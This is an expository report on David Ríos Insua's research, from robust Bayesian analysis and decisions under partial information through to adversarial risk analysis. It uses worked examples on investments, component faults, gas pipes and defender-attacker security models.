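# David Ríos Insua's robust Bayesian analysis and its use in reasoning about adversaries

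## Decisions from incomplete beliefs and preferences, 1989 to 1992

David Ríos Insua is a Spanish statistician and decision analyst at ICMAT, a research institute in Madrid, where he is a research professor. He studies how to make good decisions when knowledge is poor. His early research was in robust Bayesian analysis, the study of how much a Bayesian conclusion changes when its prior, model or utility varies within a stated class. He later helped found adversarial risk analysis, a Bayesian method for advising one party against an intelligent opponent. He studied mathematics at the Complutense University of Madrid and then, according to his ICMAT biography, took a doctorate at Leeds under the decision analyst Simon French. His thesis, *Sensitivity analysis in multi-objective decision making* (1989), and the book and papers that followed it up to 1992 address the problem that Bayesian methods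 require exact numbers, which people often cannot give.

### What a Bayesian analysis asks for

A Bayesian analysis of a decision needs probabilities and utilities. The probabilities express how likely a person thinks each possible state of the world is. The utilities express how much the person values each consequence, with attitude to risk included. The prior is the set of probabilities the person holds before taking some data into account, and the posterior is what Bayes' theorem makes of them afterwards:

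p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

where θ is a state and x the data. Suppose a broker gives a weak market next year a prior probability of 0.4, and knows that orders fall beforehand in 60% of weak years and 20% of other years. Orders fall. The posterior probability of a weak market is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or two thirds.

To compare options, the analyst computes each one's expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, and recommends the option with the highest. The usual defence is a theorem that people whose comparisons between options obey certain axioms behave as if they maximised expected utility with a single probability distribution and a single utility function. One of these axioms, completeness, requires that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

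In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) had already called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and developed a theory of utility without it. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, describes three situations in which the axiom seems inappropriate: the analyst knows only some of the person's preferences, the person cannot discriminate finely enough, or several people share the decision and disagree. Thinking harder may not resolve the incompleteness because, as Weirich argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, reflection cannot replace information or experience that the person lacks.

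Ríos Insua calls this problem decision making under partial information. A chapter of his 1990 book represents exact inputs as a point w in a space W of possible parameters (probabilities, utilities or both). The decision maker gives only constraints, which narrow w to a region S of W. The axioms that justify expected utility imply a single point, so they don't justify calculating with the whole region. *On the Foundations of Decision Making under Partial Information* (1990), a working paper he wrote at an applied systems institute near Vienna, provides a foundation for such calculations.

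### Dropping completeness

The standard theory assumes that comparisons form a weak order, meaning that they are reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself), transitive (if b is at least as good as a, and c as b, then c is at least as good as a) and complete (any two options can be compared). Ríos Insua keeps reflexivity and transitivity but drops completeness, which leaves a quasi order. A person may then have no view on how two options compare. This differs from indifference, where each option is at least as good as the other.

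The simplest result concerns choices without uncertainty. Write a ≼ b for "b is at least as good as a". On a finite set of options, ≼ is a quasi order exactly when there are value functions v₁, …, vᵣ such that

a ≼ b if and only if vₖ(a) ≤ vₖ(b) for every k.

The proof gives each option c a test that scores an option 1 if it is at least as good as c, and 0 otherwise. If b is at least as good as a, then by transitivity b scores 1 on every test where a does. If it isn't, b scores 0 on a's own test, where a scores 1 by reflexivity. Each test ranks all the options, so the incomplete ranking consists of the comparisons on which several complete rankings agree. The same idea carries over to beliefs and to preferences under risk.

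Ríos Insua's treatment of beliefs starts from a set of judgements that one event is at most as likely as another, written B ≼ C. Besides some mild conditions, such as that no event is less likely than the impossible one, he needs an axiom that he calls property P. It concerns a list of judgements B₁ ≼ C₁, …, Bₗ ≼ Cₗ and one more pair of events, B* and C*, counted r times. If every state appears equally often on the B side and on the C side, then C* ≼ B* must hold too.

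A race with four possible winners a, b, c and d shows what this amounts to. A spectator thinks "a or c" no likelier than "b or d", and "a or d" no likelier than "b or c". Adding the two judgements gives

2p(a) + p(c) + p(d) ≤ 2p(b) + p(c) + p(d),

so any probability distribution that fits them has p(a) ≤ p(b). Property P, with r = 2, obliges the spectator to accept that a is no likelier than b. Ríos Insua also reads the property as a rule about bets, with a prize of utility 1 for each listed event that occurs and a prize of utility r for the last. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, who arrived at the same condition, compare it to balancing a double-entry ledger and explain why the last pair may need repeating. Someone with complete beliefs who denies that a is at most as likely as b thereby asserts that a is likelier, and the older cancellation axiom for complete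 beliefs already rules that out. Someone with incomplete beliefs can just decline to compare them. The repetition makes a real difference: *A note on cancellation axioms for comparative probability*, published in 2016, proves that the new axiom is stronger than the old one.

With property P in place the result for beliefs is

B ≼ C if and only if p(B) ≤ p(C) for every p in P,

where P is a nonempty family of probability distributions. Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard, in *Inferring Probability Comparisons*, credit the theorem jointly to Ríos Insua and to Alon and Lehrer. The argument turns each judgement into a linear inequality on the unknown probabilities. If no distribution satisfied all the inequalities, some whole-number combination of them would make the impossible event at least as likely as the certain one, which the axioms forbid, so P has members. Suppose next that every member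 of P agrees that B is at most as likely as C. Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, then guarantees that this conclusion is a combination of the original judgements with nonnegative weights. Scaled up to whole numbers, that combination is exactly the kind of balance property P describes, and so B ≼ C was among the person's commitments all along.

Much of the earlier work on imprecise belief had studied upper and lower probabilities, the highest and lowest values an event can take. Ríos Insua instead treats the family of probability distributions as primary, and calls the fact that its members have upper and lower probabilities "interesting, but no more". For example, if a person facing three states can say only that state 2 is at least as likely as state 1, the probability of state 1 ranges from 0 to 0.5 across the family, and those of states 2 and 3 each range from 0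 to 1. The distribution (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) satisfies those bounds, and the bounds on every combination of states, but it makes state 1 more likely than state 2. Keeping only the bounds would therefore lose the person's judgement.

The family also works with Bayes' theorem. Given an event D, the person compares B and C by conditioning each member of P that gives D positive probability, so a family of priors becomes a family of posteriors. (How far data then shrink the disagreement is a matter for the later robustness literature.)

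Ríos Insua treats preferences under risk in the same way. The person compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over a finite set of consequences. He assumes that the person's preferences form a quasi order and satisfy independence (mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion leaves their comparison unchanged) and a form of continuity. He obtains a family U of utility functions such that the person considers lottery q at least as good as lottery p exactly when q's expected utility is at least as high as p's under every u in U.

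The proof is geometric. Each time the person finds q at least as good as p, the difference q − p gives a vector. By independence, adding or stretching these vectors gives more vectors of the same kind, so they form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Such a cone consists of all the vectors that lie on or to a chosen side of every plane in some collection of planes through the origin. The coefficients of each plane serve as one utility function. Without continuity, Ríos Insua still gets a utility function that respects all the stated preferences, provided they are not trivial, but it may also imply preferences the person has not stated.

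Putting the two families together gives the rule for whole decisions. Option b is at least as good as option a if and only if

E(u, p(a)) ≤ E(u, p(b)) for every u in U and every p in P,

where p(a) is the lottery that option a yields under the distribution p.

This last step is the weakest. The axioms treat beliefs and preferences separately, and Ríos Insua then compares options by pairing every probability with every utility. Nau objects that such arbitrary pairing "lacks a compelling axiomatic basis", though he grants that it arises naturally when people assess the two independently, as they often do in practice. If a committee has two members, each with a probability distribution and a utility function, the rule ranks one option above another only when four analyses agree. Two of those analyses combine one member's beliefs with the other's values and so represent neither member. As a result,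 the rule will leave some options unranked even though both members agree on their order. Nau's own theory starts from joint preferences over acts and arrives at sets of matched probability-utility pairs, but it requires a stronger axiom on how preferences carry over from one state to another. In a second article, *Foundations for a robust theory of decision making* (1992), Ríos Insua returned to the axioms for the two sets in what he calls the simple case.

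### Which options survive

A unanimity rule seldom ranks every option, so the theory needs another notion of a solution. Ríos Insua uses the nondominated options. An option is nondominated if no other option does at least as well under every admissible probability and utility and better under at least one. He also considers potentially optimal options, which are best under at least one admissible probability and utility. In principle, he says, a person with partial information need only look at the nondominated options. But if the true probability and utility became known, the best choice would be a potentially optimal option, so he ends by recommending the options that pass both tests. The analysis then amounts to a family of ordinary Bayesian analyses, and its conclusions rest on what they have in common.

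He illustrates this with a broker who must choose one of six investments for a year, an example he adapted from a textbook by French. Payoffs depend on the level of market activity. The broker gives very low activity a probability between 0.20 and 0.50, low between 0.20 and 0.40, medium between 0.10 and 0.40, and high between 0.10 and 0.60. The broker also thinks very low or low activity is at least as likely as medium or high. This limits the combined probability of medium and high to 0.50. Since medium has a probability of at least 0.10, high can have at most 0.40, rather than the 0.60 its own range allows.

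The payoffs take seven levels. The best has utility 1 and the worst 0, and the five in between have ranges, from 0.85 to 0.95 for the highest of them down to 0.30 to 0.60 for the lowest. Some neighbouring ranges overlap, so further constraints keep the utilities in the right order. Given all the stated judgements, investments 1, 2, 4 and 6 are both nondominated and potentially optimal, so the broker can rule out investments 3 and 5. These judgements don't determine which of the remaining four to choose, and picking one requires either more information or another rule.

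### When the beliefs do not settle the choice

A smaller example, constructed here, shows how much the further rule matters. There are two states, and the probability p of state 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Payoffs are in units of utility, so only the beliefs are imprecise. An option's regret at a given p is its shortfall from the best option at that p.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility | Lowest expected utility | Largest regret |
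|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10p | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

D is out, because C beats it at every p. Nothing dominates C: A falls to 3 when p is 0.3, and B falls to 4 when p is 0.6. Yet C is never the best option. Whatever p is, either A or B has an expected utility of at least 5. So A, B and C are nondominated, while only A and B are potentially optimal. (If the person could toss a fair coin between A and B, the toss would be worth 5 at every p and would dominate C. The example, like the working paper's, allows only the listed options.)

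Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best is smallest, which here is B. Maximin expected utility selects the option whose lowest expected utility over the class is highest, which here is C. Two people with identical beliefs and utilities therefore choose differently if they use different rules, and their beliefs don't determine which of them is right. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, makes the same point with his own numerical example and a wider set of criteria.

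Ríos Insua objected to such additions. His book *Sensitivity Analysis in Multi-objective Decision Making* (1990), which shares the thesis's title, criticises other solution concepts as ad hoc. The example partly supports that criticism of maximin, which recommends C even though no admissible belief would make it the best option. But "ad hoc" is a little harsh, since Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derive maximin from their own axioms in a 1989 article, which the 1992 journal version of the working paper cites. A person who wants the best guaranteed expected utility also has a reason to take C. Refusing to add a rule has a drawback too, because the theory stops at a shortlist and the person must still choose something.

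### From axioms to sensitivity analysis

Ríos Insua preferred to narrow the shortlist by asking the person for more information. French and Ríos Insua (1991) start from the observation that people keep revising their inputs as they see what their judgements imply, and sometimes that the judgements conflict. Sensitivity analysis can direct that effort to the inputs that matter most to the choice. In the small example, the most useful question is which state is likelier. If the person decides that state 1 is no likelier than state 2, p is at most 0.5, B dominates everything else, and minimax regret and maximin lead to the same choice. A would still tie with B at p = 0.5, so it would be potentially optimal even though B dominates it, which is why passing one test is not enough. If the person decided the opposite, A would be just as clearly the best option. Replacing the lower limit of 0.3 with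 a more exact figure would help less, since any figure below 0.45 would leave the same three options on the shortlist.

The book gives algorithms for applying these definitions to real problems. To test whether option j dominates option k, the analyst finds the point w in S at which j does worst relative to k. If j is not behind k at that point, and is ahead at some point in S, it dominates k. Comparing six investments this way means solving an optimisation problem for each of thirty ordered pairs, before checking for potential optimality. When both probabilities and utilities are uncertain, the problems are bilinear, because each expected utility multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown utilities. The book treats this case separately from the easier linear one.

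The framework lets every input change at once, whereas varying one number at a time can miss a reversal that takes two small changes together. But French noted in 1992 that it meant solving a great many mathematical programmes. Proll, Salhi and Ríos Insua (2001), in *Improving an optimization-based framework for sensitivity analysis in multi-criteria decision-making*, were still looking for ways to solve fewer of them, because the computing load could put people off using the method in a decision conference, where a group expects answers almost in real time.

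## How far a conclusion depends on its prior: the two books of 2000

A statistician who needs a prior is in much the same position as the broker with six investments, because an expert's statements rarely single out one distribution. Suppose an expert thinks an unknown quantity θ is as likely to be above 0 as below it, has an even chance of lying between −1 and 1, and is less likely to take values further out. Both a normal and a Cauchy distribution fit this description, but the Cauchy gives far more probability to extreme values. The statistician then measures θ with a standard normal error. If the measurement is 1, the posterior mean of θ is 0.69 with the normal prior and 0.52 with the Cauchy. If it is 10, the means are 6.87 and 9.80, and nothing the expert said favours either answer. In a lecture (Ruggeri 2018, *Bayesian Robustness*), the Italian statistician Fabrizio Ruggeri opens his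 case for robustness with this example, which he takes from James Berger.

*Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2000), which Ríos Insua edited with Ruggeri, responds to the old complaint that Bayesian results rest on subjective inputs. Its 21 chapters cover sensitivity to the prior, the model and the loss (utility with its sign reversed), then computation and applications such as gas pipelines, medicine and software reliability. Ríos Insua wrote the first chapter, a non-technical overview, with Berger and Ruggeri, and the second, on foundations, with Regino Criado. The foundations chapter discusses axioms of the kind Ríos Insua had studied in 1990 and gives reasons why Bayesians can hardly avoid robustness analysis in practice.

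The other book, *Statistical Decision Theory* (2000), written with Simon French, is a general survey. It treats inference together with the decisions it supports, and relates the statistical theory to decision analysis as economists, psychologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers practise it. French and Ríos Insua had already answered the complaint about subjectivity in a paper with three colleagues, *Sensitivity analysis in statistical decision theory* (Ríos Insua, Martín and colleagues, 1997). They accepted that the prior and the utility function are subjective, and proposed varying both to see how much difference it makes. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger's demanding standard that an answer is good only if any reasonable model and prior would give approximately the same one.

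### The working cycle

The analyst states a class of priors, then computes the lowest and highest values that the answer takes over the class. If the difference is too small to matter, the analysis stops, and nobody has to choose among the priors. If it is large, Ríos Insua and Ruggeri advise refining the class with further judgements, collecting more data, or both. Ruggeri suggests a minimax rule or a convenient prior from the class only when the range is still large and nobody can narrow the class further. He then reports the range next to the answer.

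One well-chosen question about the prior can remove most of the spread in an estimate. In Ruggeri's example of accidents among a company's workers, fixing only the prior's quartiles left the estimated rate for 1988 anywhere between 0.05 and 0.58. He worked out which of the four intervals between quartiles contributed most to the spread and split that interval, which narrowed the range to between 0.15 and 0.24.

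Whether a range of posterior estimates matters depends on the decision. A chapter of the 2000 volume ranks gas pipes for replacement, and Ruggeri's lecture reworks the case with classes of priors. The cast-iron pipes fall into eight groups by location, diameter and depth. With three quantiles for each group, taken from the experts' opinions, the posterior mean failure rate per kilometre per year ranged from 0.147 to 0.305 for narrow shallow pipes under roads and from 0.116 to 0.167 for wide shallow pipes under roads. These ranges overlap, so the company could not be sure which group was worse. With seven quantiles they shrank to 0.187–0.249 and 0.127–0.147, and the narrow shallow pipes had the highest rate of all eight groups under every prior in the class. Their rate was still uncertain by about a third, but that no longer affected which pipes to replace first.

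### Contamination classes

Classes built from quantiles start with a few features of the prior. An ε-contamination class starts with a complete prior and allows for some error in it. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied priors of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where π₀ is the base prior, q is some other prior and ε is the amount of error that the expert thinks possible. If q can be any prior at all, an event A with base probability P₀(A) has a prior probability between (1 − ε)P₀(A) and (1 − ε)P₀(A) + ε.

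The posterior reaches its extremes when q puts all its weight on a single value of θ. To make A as probable as possible, that value is the one inside A that makes the data most likely. To make A as improbable as possible, it is the one outside A that does so. This gives

highest P(A | x) = [(1 − ε)m₀P₀(A | x) + εL₁] / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εL₁]

lowest P(A | x) = (1 − ε)m₀P₀(A | x) / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εL₀]

where m₀ is the probability of the data under the base prior, P₀(A | x) is the base posterior, and L₁ and L₀ are the highest likelihoods inside and outside A.

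An engineer gives a component a 0.10 probability of being faulty and sets ε at 0.10. The prior probability of a fault then lies between 0.09 and 0.19. A test gives a result ten times as likely for a faulty component as for a sound one. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so L₁ can be set to 10 and L₀ to 1. Then m₀ is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and m₀P₀(A | x) is 1. The posterior probability of a fault lies between 0.9/1.81, or about 0.50, and 1.9/2.71, or about 0.70. The base prior alone gives 0.53.

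If the engineer replaces components whose probability of a fault exceeds 0.40, the decision is robust, since every prior in the class leads to replacement. With a threshold of 0.60 it isn't, because some priors lead to replacement but the base prior does not. The posterior reaches 0.60 when the prior is about 0.13, so it would help the engineer to know whether the prior probability of a fault is above or below that figure. A second, independent test of the same strength would also make the decision robust. The range would be 0.91 to 0.96 if that test also pointed to a fault, and would return to 0.09 to 0.19 if it pointed equally strongly the other way.

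Without another judgement or test, the engineer needs a further rule, and these rules also disagree. Berger and Berliner choose the prior in the class that makes the data most probable. Here that prior is 0.19, which leads to replacement. A threshold of 0.60 corresponds to a loss of 6 for replacing a sound component and 4 for leaving a faulty one in place. With those losses, minimax regret narrowly favours leaving the component alone.

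### Small changes, and changes to other inputs

The range of answers over a whole class of priors measures global sensitivity. Local sensitivity is the rate at which the answer changes as the prior starts to move away from the base prior in a given direction. For the engineer, as ε grows from zero, the posterior rises by about 2.5 per unit of ε if all the contamination is on "faulty" and falls by about 0.28 if it is all on "sound". This derivative shows which error in the prior would matter more, and it is often easier to compute than the range, but it is reliable only for small changes. Extrapolating from it gives an upper bound of 0.551 at ε = 0.01, where the exact figure is 0.550, but 0.78 at ε = 0.10, where the exact figure is 0.70.

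The likelihood can matter more than the prior. Ruggeri reports a calculation by N. D. Shyamalkumar, who wrote the volume's chapter on the subject, for a single measurement of θ and a standard normal prior with ε = 0.10 and symmetric contaminations that have a single peak at zero. If the measurement is 6 and its error is normal, the posterior mean lies between 2.87 and 5.87. If the error follows a Cauchy distribution with the same median and quartiles, the posterior mean lies between 0.33 and 2.88. The two ranges barely overlap, so uncertainty about the error distribution matters more here than uncertainty about the prior. The same can happen in the engineer's case. If the likelihood ratio might be 5 rather than 10, the posterior under the base prior might be 0.36, which is below the replacement threshold of 0.40, so the decision to replace is no longer robust.

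Even so, most of the literature is about the prior, as *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) notes. Ruggeri explains that the prior is the controversial part of Bayesian analysis and the easier part to compute with, and that classes of likelihoods are hard to interpret. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, grants that imprecision in the model is typically more important, but thinks statisticians deal with it better by comparing and testing models. This is reasonable when there are enough data to tell the models apart, but a single measurement of 6 is not enough.

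The loss function determines which answer is best. The best estimate of θ is the posterior mean under squared error loss and the posterior median under absolute error loss. Adding a constant to a loss function changes every expected loss but not the best action, so a wide range of expected losses may not affect the decision.

### Varying beliefs and utilities together

The engineer's case shows how checking one input at a time can miss a reversal. Suppose the engineer's threshold is 0.45, but uncertainty about the losses means it could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.51. With the threshold at 0.45, the engineer should replace the component under every prior in the class, since the posterior never falls below 0.497. With the base prior, whose posterior is 0.526, the engineer should also replace it at every threshold up to 0.51. Each check suggests that the decision is robust. But the two changes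 together exceed the margin between the posterior and the threshold, so if the posterior is 0.497 and the threshold is 0.51, the engineer should leave the component alone.

*Joint Sensitivity in Bayesian Decision Theory* (Martín, Ríos Insua and Ruggeri, 2003) provides tools for finding such reversals. The authors perturb the prior and the utility at once, using contamination classes for both, and look for changes in the ranking of the options. Their methods also identify the judgements on which the choice depends most. A follow-up, *Optimal alternative robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory* (Ruggeri, Martín and Ríos Insua, 2003), extends the approach to other kinds of neighbourhood and looks for the direction of change to which a choice is most sensitive. The two papers bring the joint variation of the 1990 book into a literature that had mostly held utilities fixed.

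### Absurd priors and useless ranges

Classes that are easy to state often contain priors that nobody would hold. A class defined by quantiles doesn't restrict how probability is spread between them, so it includes priors that put all their probability on a few points. Pericchi calls such priors "very wild", and he observes that the class of all distributions usually leads to posterior probabilities ranging from 0 to 1, which is uninformative. Ruggeri lists contamination classes that allow every possible q among the "useless classes" for which the range is easy to compute.

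Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, show that for some broad classes of priors, the posterior range stays as wide as possible however much data the analyst collects. This happens because the analyst looks for the worst prior after seeing the data. A broad class contains priors under which those data were almost impossible except at some value of θ that gives an extreme answer. Bayes' theorem then moves nearly all the probability to that value.

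Robust Bayesians reply by removing these priors. Pericchi distinguishes a reasonable class of priors, judged only as a whole, from a class of reasonable priors, each of which the expert could hold. Robust Bayesians want the latter, so they can justifiably exclude a prior that no expert would accept. Even the mild requirement that a prior have a single peak excludes a great many. In an example that Ruggeri takes from Berger and Anthony O'Hagan, a class fixes the prior probabilities of six intervals, and the posterior probability that θ lies between 0 and 1 ranges from 0.21 to 0.60. Requiring the prior to have a single peak as well narrows the range to between 0.32 and 0.45.

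Some of the sensible classes of priors are hard to compute with, which helps to explain why applications are scarce. Pericchi notes that quantile classes in higher dimensions need constraints on shape, which make them less tractable. The publisher of the 2000 volume described the impact on applied work as "yet to be seen", and in 2018 Ruggeri still found very few applications and no adequate software. Most analysts who check sensitivity to the prior do so by informally comparing a handful of priors. Econometricians have since taken up the full method, and *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* reviews several ways of constructing the set of priors.

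### The class as a judgement

Choosing a class of priors also requires judgement, and a different class can give a different verdict. Cattaneo (2013), in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, gives an example with seven trials, six of them successes, and a bet on the eighth that is worth taking if the probability of success exceeds 0.8. Two standard priors for someone who knows almost nothing lead to different decisions, since the uniform prior gives 0.78 and Jeffreys' prior gives 0.81. A popular class of priors has a setting s, itself an arbitrary choice, which fixes how much weight the prior carries against the data. With s = 1, the probability of success ranges from 0.75 to 0.875, so the decision is not robust. With s = 1/3, it ranges from 0.82 to 0.86, so the bet is worth taking under every prior in the class.

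Robust Bayesians can reply that a class still records what people know more accurately. *Robust Bayesian Analysis with Epsilon-Contaminated Classes (Unimodal)*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, starts from the premise that experts can realistically express prior information only as a class. Cattaneo himself mentions that the classes for different values of s are nested, which also lessens the problem. A decision robust over a large class is robust over every smaller class inside it, so an analyst unsure which class to use can choose a larger one.

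The engineer can also calculate how large ε would have to be to change the decision. At a threshold of 0.40, replacement remains the right choice until ε reaches about 0.38. At 0.60, the decision based on the base prior no longer holds once ε passes about 0.03. The first decision is therefore much safer than the second, whether or not 0.10 is the correct value. The objection does show that "robust" means little unless the analyst also states the class of priors.

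### Averaging over the class

A strict Bayesian may ask why the analyst stops at a class of priors. If unsure which prior is right, the engineer can put a probability distribution over the priors and average them, which yields a single prior and a single answer. Ruggeri accepts this "pure" Bayesian option and lists it, in the form of hierarchical models, among inherently robust procedures.

But the extra distribution is one more exact input of the kind that the expert could not supply. If the engineer spreads probability evenly over priors from 0.09 to 0.19, the average prior is 0.14 and the posterior is 0.62, which is above the 0.60 threshold, so the engineer replaces the component. If the probability declines steadily from a peak at 0.09 to zero at 0.19, the average prior is about 0.12 and the posterior is 0.58, so the engineer leaves the component in place. Choosing between these two distributions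 without evidence would be arbitrary, and one of Ruggeri's stated aims for robust analysis is to avoid arbitrary assumptions.

Averaging over the priors cannot take the posterior outside the range of 0.50 to 0.70, so it is unnecessary at a threshold of 0.40. At 0.60, its value depends on whether the engineer has evidence, such as fault records from similar components, that some priors are more plausible than others. If so, averaging uses information that the class of priors alone leaves out. Ríos Insua later used averaging himself when he placed distributions over an opponent's probabilities and utilities.

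## Uncertainty about an adversary, 2009 to 2016

The broker's market and the engineer's component do not react to anyone's decisions about them. A terrorist or a rival bidder does, and may also hide information or spread false information. In 2006 and 2007 Ríos Insua took part in a programme on risk at SAMSI, a statistics institute in Durham, North Carolina. There he began to work on such opponents with David Banks, a statistician at Duke University, and Jesús Ríos, a decision analyst. The three introduced adversarial risk analysis (ARA) in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). ARA advises one party, the Defender, by treating the choice of the opponent, the Attacker, as uncertain and forecasting it from a model of the Attacker's own decision problem. (Their papers call the Defender "she" and the Attacker "he".)

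### Why they rejected common knowledge

The standard tool for such problems is game theory, which usually looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. To compute one, an analyst needs the utilities and probabilities of both sides. Game theorists usually assume that these are common knowledge, meaning that the players know them and know that the others do too. Ríos and Ríos Insua (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call this assumption unrealistic for counterterrorism, where each side tries to conceal what it wants, believes and can do.

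Game theorists can handle secrets with a method John Harsanyi proposed in the 1960s. It gives each player a "type", which stands for the player's private information, and sets a prior over everyone's types. Players know only their own type, but the prior is common knowledge. Ríos and Ríos Insua object that the players would still have to disclose their true beliefs about each other. Ríos, Ríos Insua and Banks (2008), in *One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding*, give the example of a sealed-bid auction between Daphne and Apollo, neither of whom knows what the object is worth to the other. To use Harsanyi's solution, Daphne would have to know what Apollo believes about her valuation, and Apollo would have to know what Daphne believes about his, but rival bidders have little reason to tell each other.

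In a 2009 talk by Ríos, Ríos Insua and Banks, Jesús Ríos added that a game can have several equilibria, and the theory may not determine which one to expect. He also objected that equilibrium analysis treats the players symmetrically, whereas the Defender wants advice for her own side.

The talk also acknowledged earlier work. The asymmetry came from Howard Raiffa, who proposed advising one party using a probabilistic description of how the others will behave. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey had argued in 1982 that a player should maximise expected utility, treating the opponent's choice as one more uncertain quantity. Harsanyi rejected this in a published comment. According to Ríos and Ríos Insua, the key objection is that the probabilities of an opponent's actions are hard to assess. ARA is mainly a procedure for assessing them, which is why *Computational adversarial risk analysis for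 general security games* (2025) credits it with making the earlier sketches by Kadane, Larkey and Raiffa operational.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema had already tried something similar in 2002. They estimated the Attacker's probabilities and utilities, computed the expected utility of each attack, and gave each attack a probability proportional to its expected utility. If two attacks had expected utilities of 6 and 4, their probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.4. Ríos and Ríos Insua point out that an Attacker who maximises expected utility would always choose the first attack. In ARA, the second attack gets some probability only because the Defender may be wrong about the Attacker's expected utilities.

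### The sequential Defend-Attack model

In the sequential model, the Defender chooses a defence d, the Attacker sees it and chooses an attack a, and an outcome s follows. For example, a company might install security software, and a hacker then decides whether to attack. The Defender has a utility u(d, s) and a probability p(s | d, a) for each outcome. The Attacker has his own utilities and probabilities, and may disagree with the Defender about how likely an attack is to succeed.

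If the Defender knew the Attacker's utilities and probabilities, she could work out his best response to each defence and choose accordingly, which is the game-theoretic solution. In ARA she instead states random utilities and probabilities, a distribution F that expresses her uncertainty about his. The analyst draws a utility function uᵢ and a set of probabilities pᵢ from F, and for each defence finds the attack aᵢ*(d) that maximises

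Σₛ uᵢ(a, s) pᵢ(s | d, a).

After N draws, the forecast is the share of draws in which each attack was the Attacker's best:

P(a | d) ≈ (number of draws with aᵢ*(d) = a) / N.

The Defender then chooses the defence that maximises her own expected utility,

Σₐ P(a | d) Σₛ u(d, s) p(s | d, a).

A small example, made up for this report, shows the steps. An attempt costs the hacker 1, and the company thinks success is worth between 0 and 10 to him, with all values equally likely. Both sides put the chance of success at 0.2 if the company has extra protection and 0.5 if it doesn't. In a draw where success is worth 4, he attacks an unprotected company, since 0.5 × 4 is more than 1, but not a protected one, since 0.2 × 4 is less than 1. Across all draws, he attacks a protected company 50% of the time and an unprotected one 80% of the time.

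Suppose a successful attack costs the company 100 and protection costs 25. The expected cost is 25 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 35 with protection and 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 without, so the company should buy protection. An analyst who treated attacks like storms, with a probability of 0.8 whatever the company did, would get 41 with protection and advise against it. That analyst would miss the deterrent effect, which the forecast includes because the probability of attack depends on d.

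The model assumes that the Attacker maximises expected utility. In *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Ríos Insua, Banks and Ríos (2016) relax this assumption by assigning probabilities to several models of how the opponent reasons and updating those probabilities as they observe his choices.

When both sides choose at the same time, the Attacker has to guess what the Defender will do. To forecast his choice, the Defender must model his beliefs about hers, which depend on what he thinks she believes about his, and so on without end. Assuming common knowledge removes this regress. Ríos and Ríos Insua instead let the Defender model as many levels as she has information for, then finish with a direct judgement or a noninformative distribution, one meant to favour no particular value. In their example, the US government decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights while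 terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking. The government thinks that the terrorists belong, with probability 0.8, to a class that can analyse its decision. It has no information about what they think it expects them to do, so it uses a uniform distribution for this. The forecast probability of an attempt is 0.84 for this class, 0.39 for a less understood class, and 0.75 overall. The expected utility is then 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without. Ríos and Ríos Insua want the last distribution to pass a sensitivity test before anyone relies on the answer. On their figures, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 0.31 (a calculation made here), which is well below the forecast of 0.75.

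### From a set of judgements to a distribution

The unanimity rule of 1990 often left several options to choose from. In adversarial risk analysis (ARA), the Defender puts a distribution over the Attacker's possible probabilities and utilities. This produces a single forecast of what the Attacker will do, and usually a single best choice for the Defender.

The change is reasonable. The 1990 theory deals with gaps in a person's own beliefs and preferences, and there may be no fact about which exact numbers would fill them. In the basic ARA model, the Attacker has exact probabilities and utilities that the Defender doesn't know. Bayesians normally give such unknown quantities a distribution, as they would the failure rate of a pipe. But the Defender still has to state that distribution exactly, as the engineer did when averaging over priors.

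Another example by Ríos and Ríos Insua shows how a Defender can gain by using the distribution. She has split her resources equally between two sites, and the chance that an attack fails equals the share of resources at the site attacked. The Attacker doesn't know the split but will see any resources she moves. If he knew the split, she should leave it unchanged, which would give her a 0.5 chance of stopping him. But she believes he probably overestimates what she has at site 1. Under ARA, she should move 15% of the total from site 1 to site 2, because the forecast probability that he will then attack site 2 is 0.94. Her chance of stopping him rises to 0.94 × 0.65 + 0.06 × 0.35, or about 0.63.

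If she knew only that he might attack either site, she would keep the equal split under maximin expected utility, because it guarantees 0.5. Moving resources is better if she is right about his mistake, but leaves her with 0.35 if he attacks site 1 after all.

### How much came from robust Bayesian analysis

In their accounts, ARA's founders trace it to sources other than Ríos Insua's two decades of work on imprecise inputs. Ríos and Ríos Insua cite the 2000 volume *Robust Bayesian Analysis* for "another possibility", a sensitivity analysis by the Defender over the adversary's likely actions, which they warn may be "too involved computationally" in complex problems. They cite the other book of 2000, *Statistical Decision Theory*, for expected utility and noninformative distributions. Ruggeri, who co-edited the robustness volume, was also at SAMSI when the work began, but in his lectures *Adversarial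 Risk Analysis* he calls his involvement at that time "very minor".

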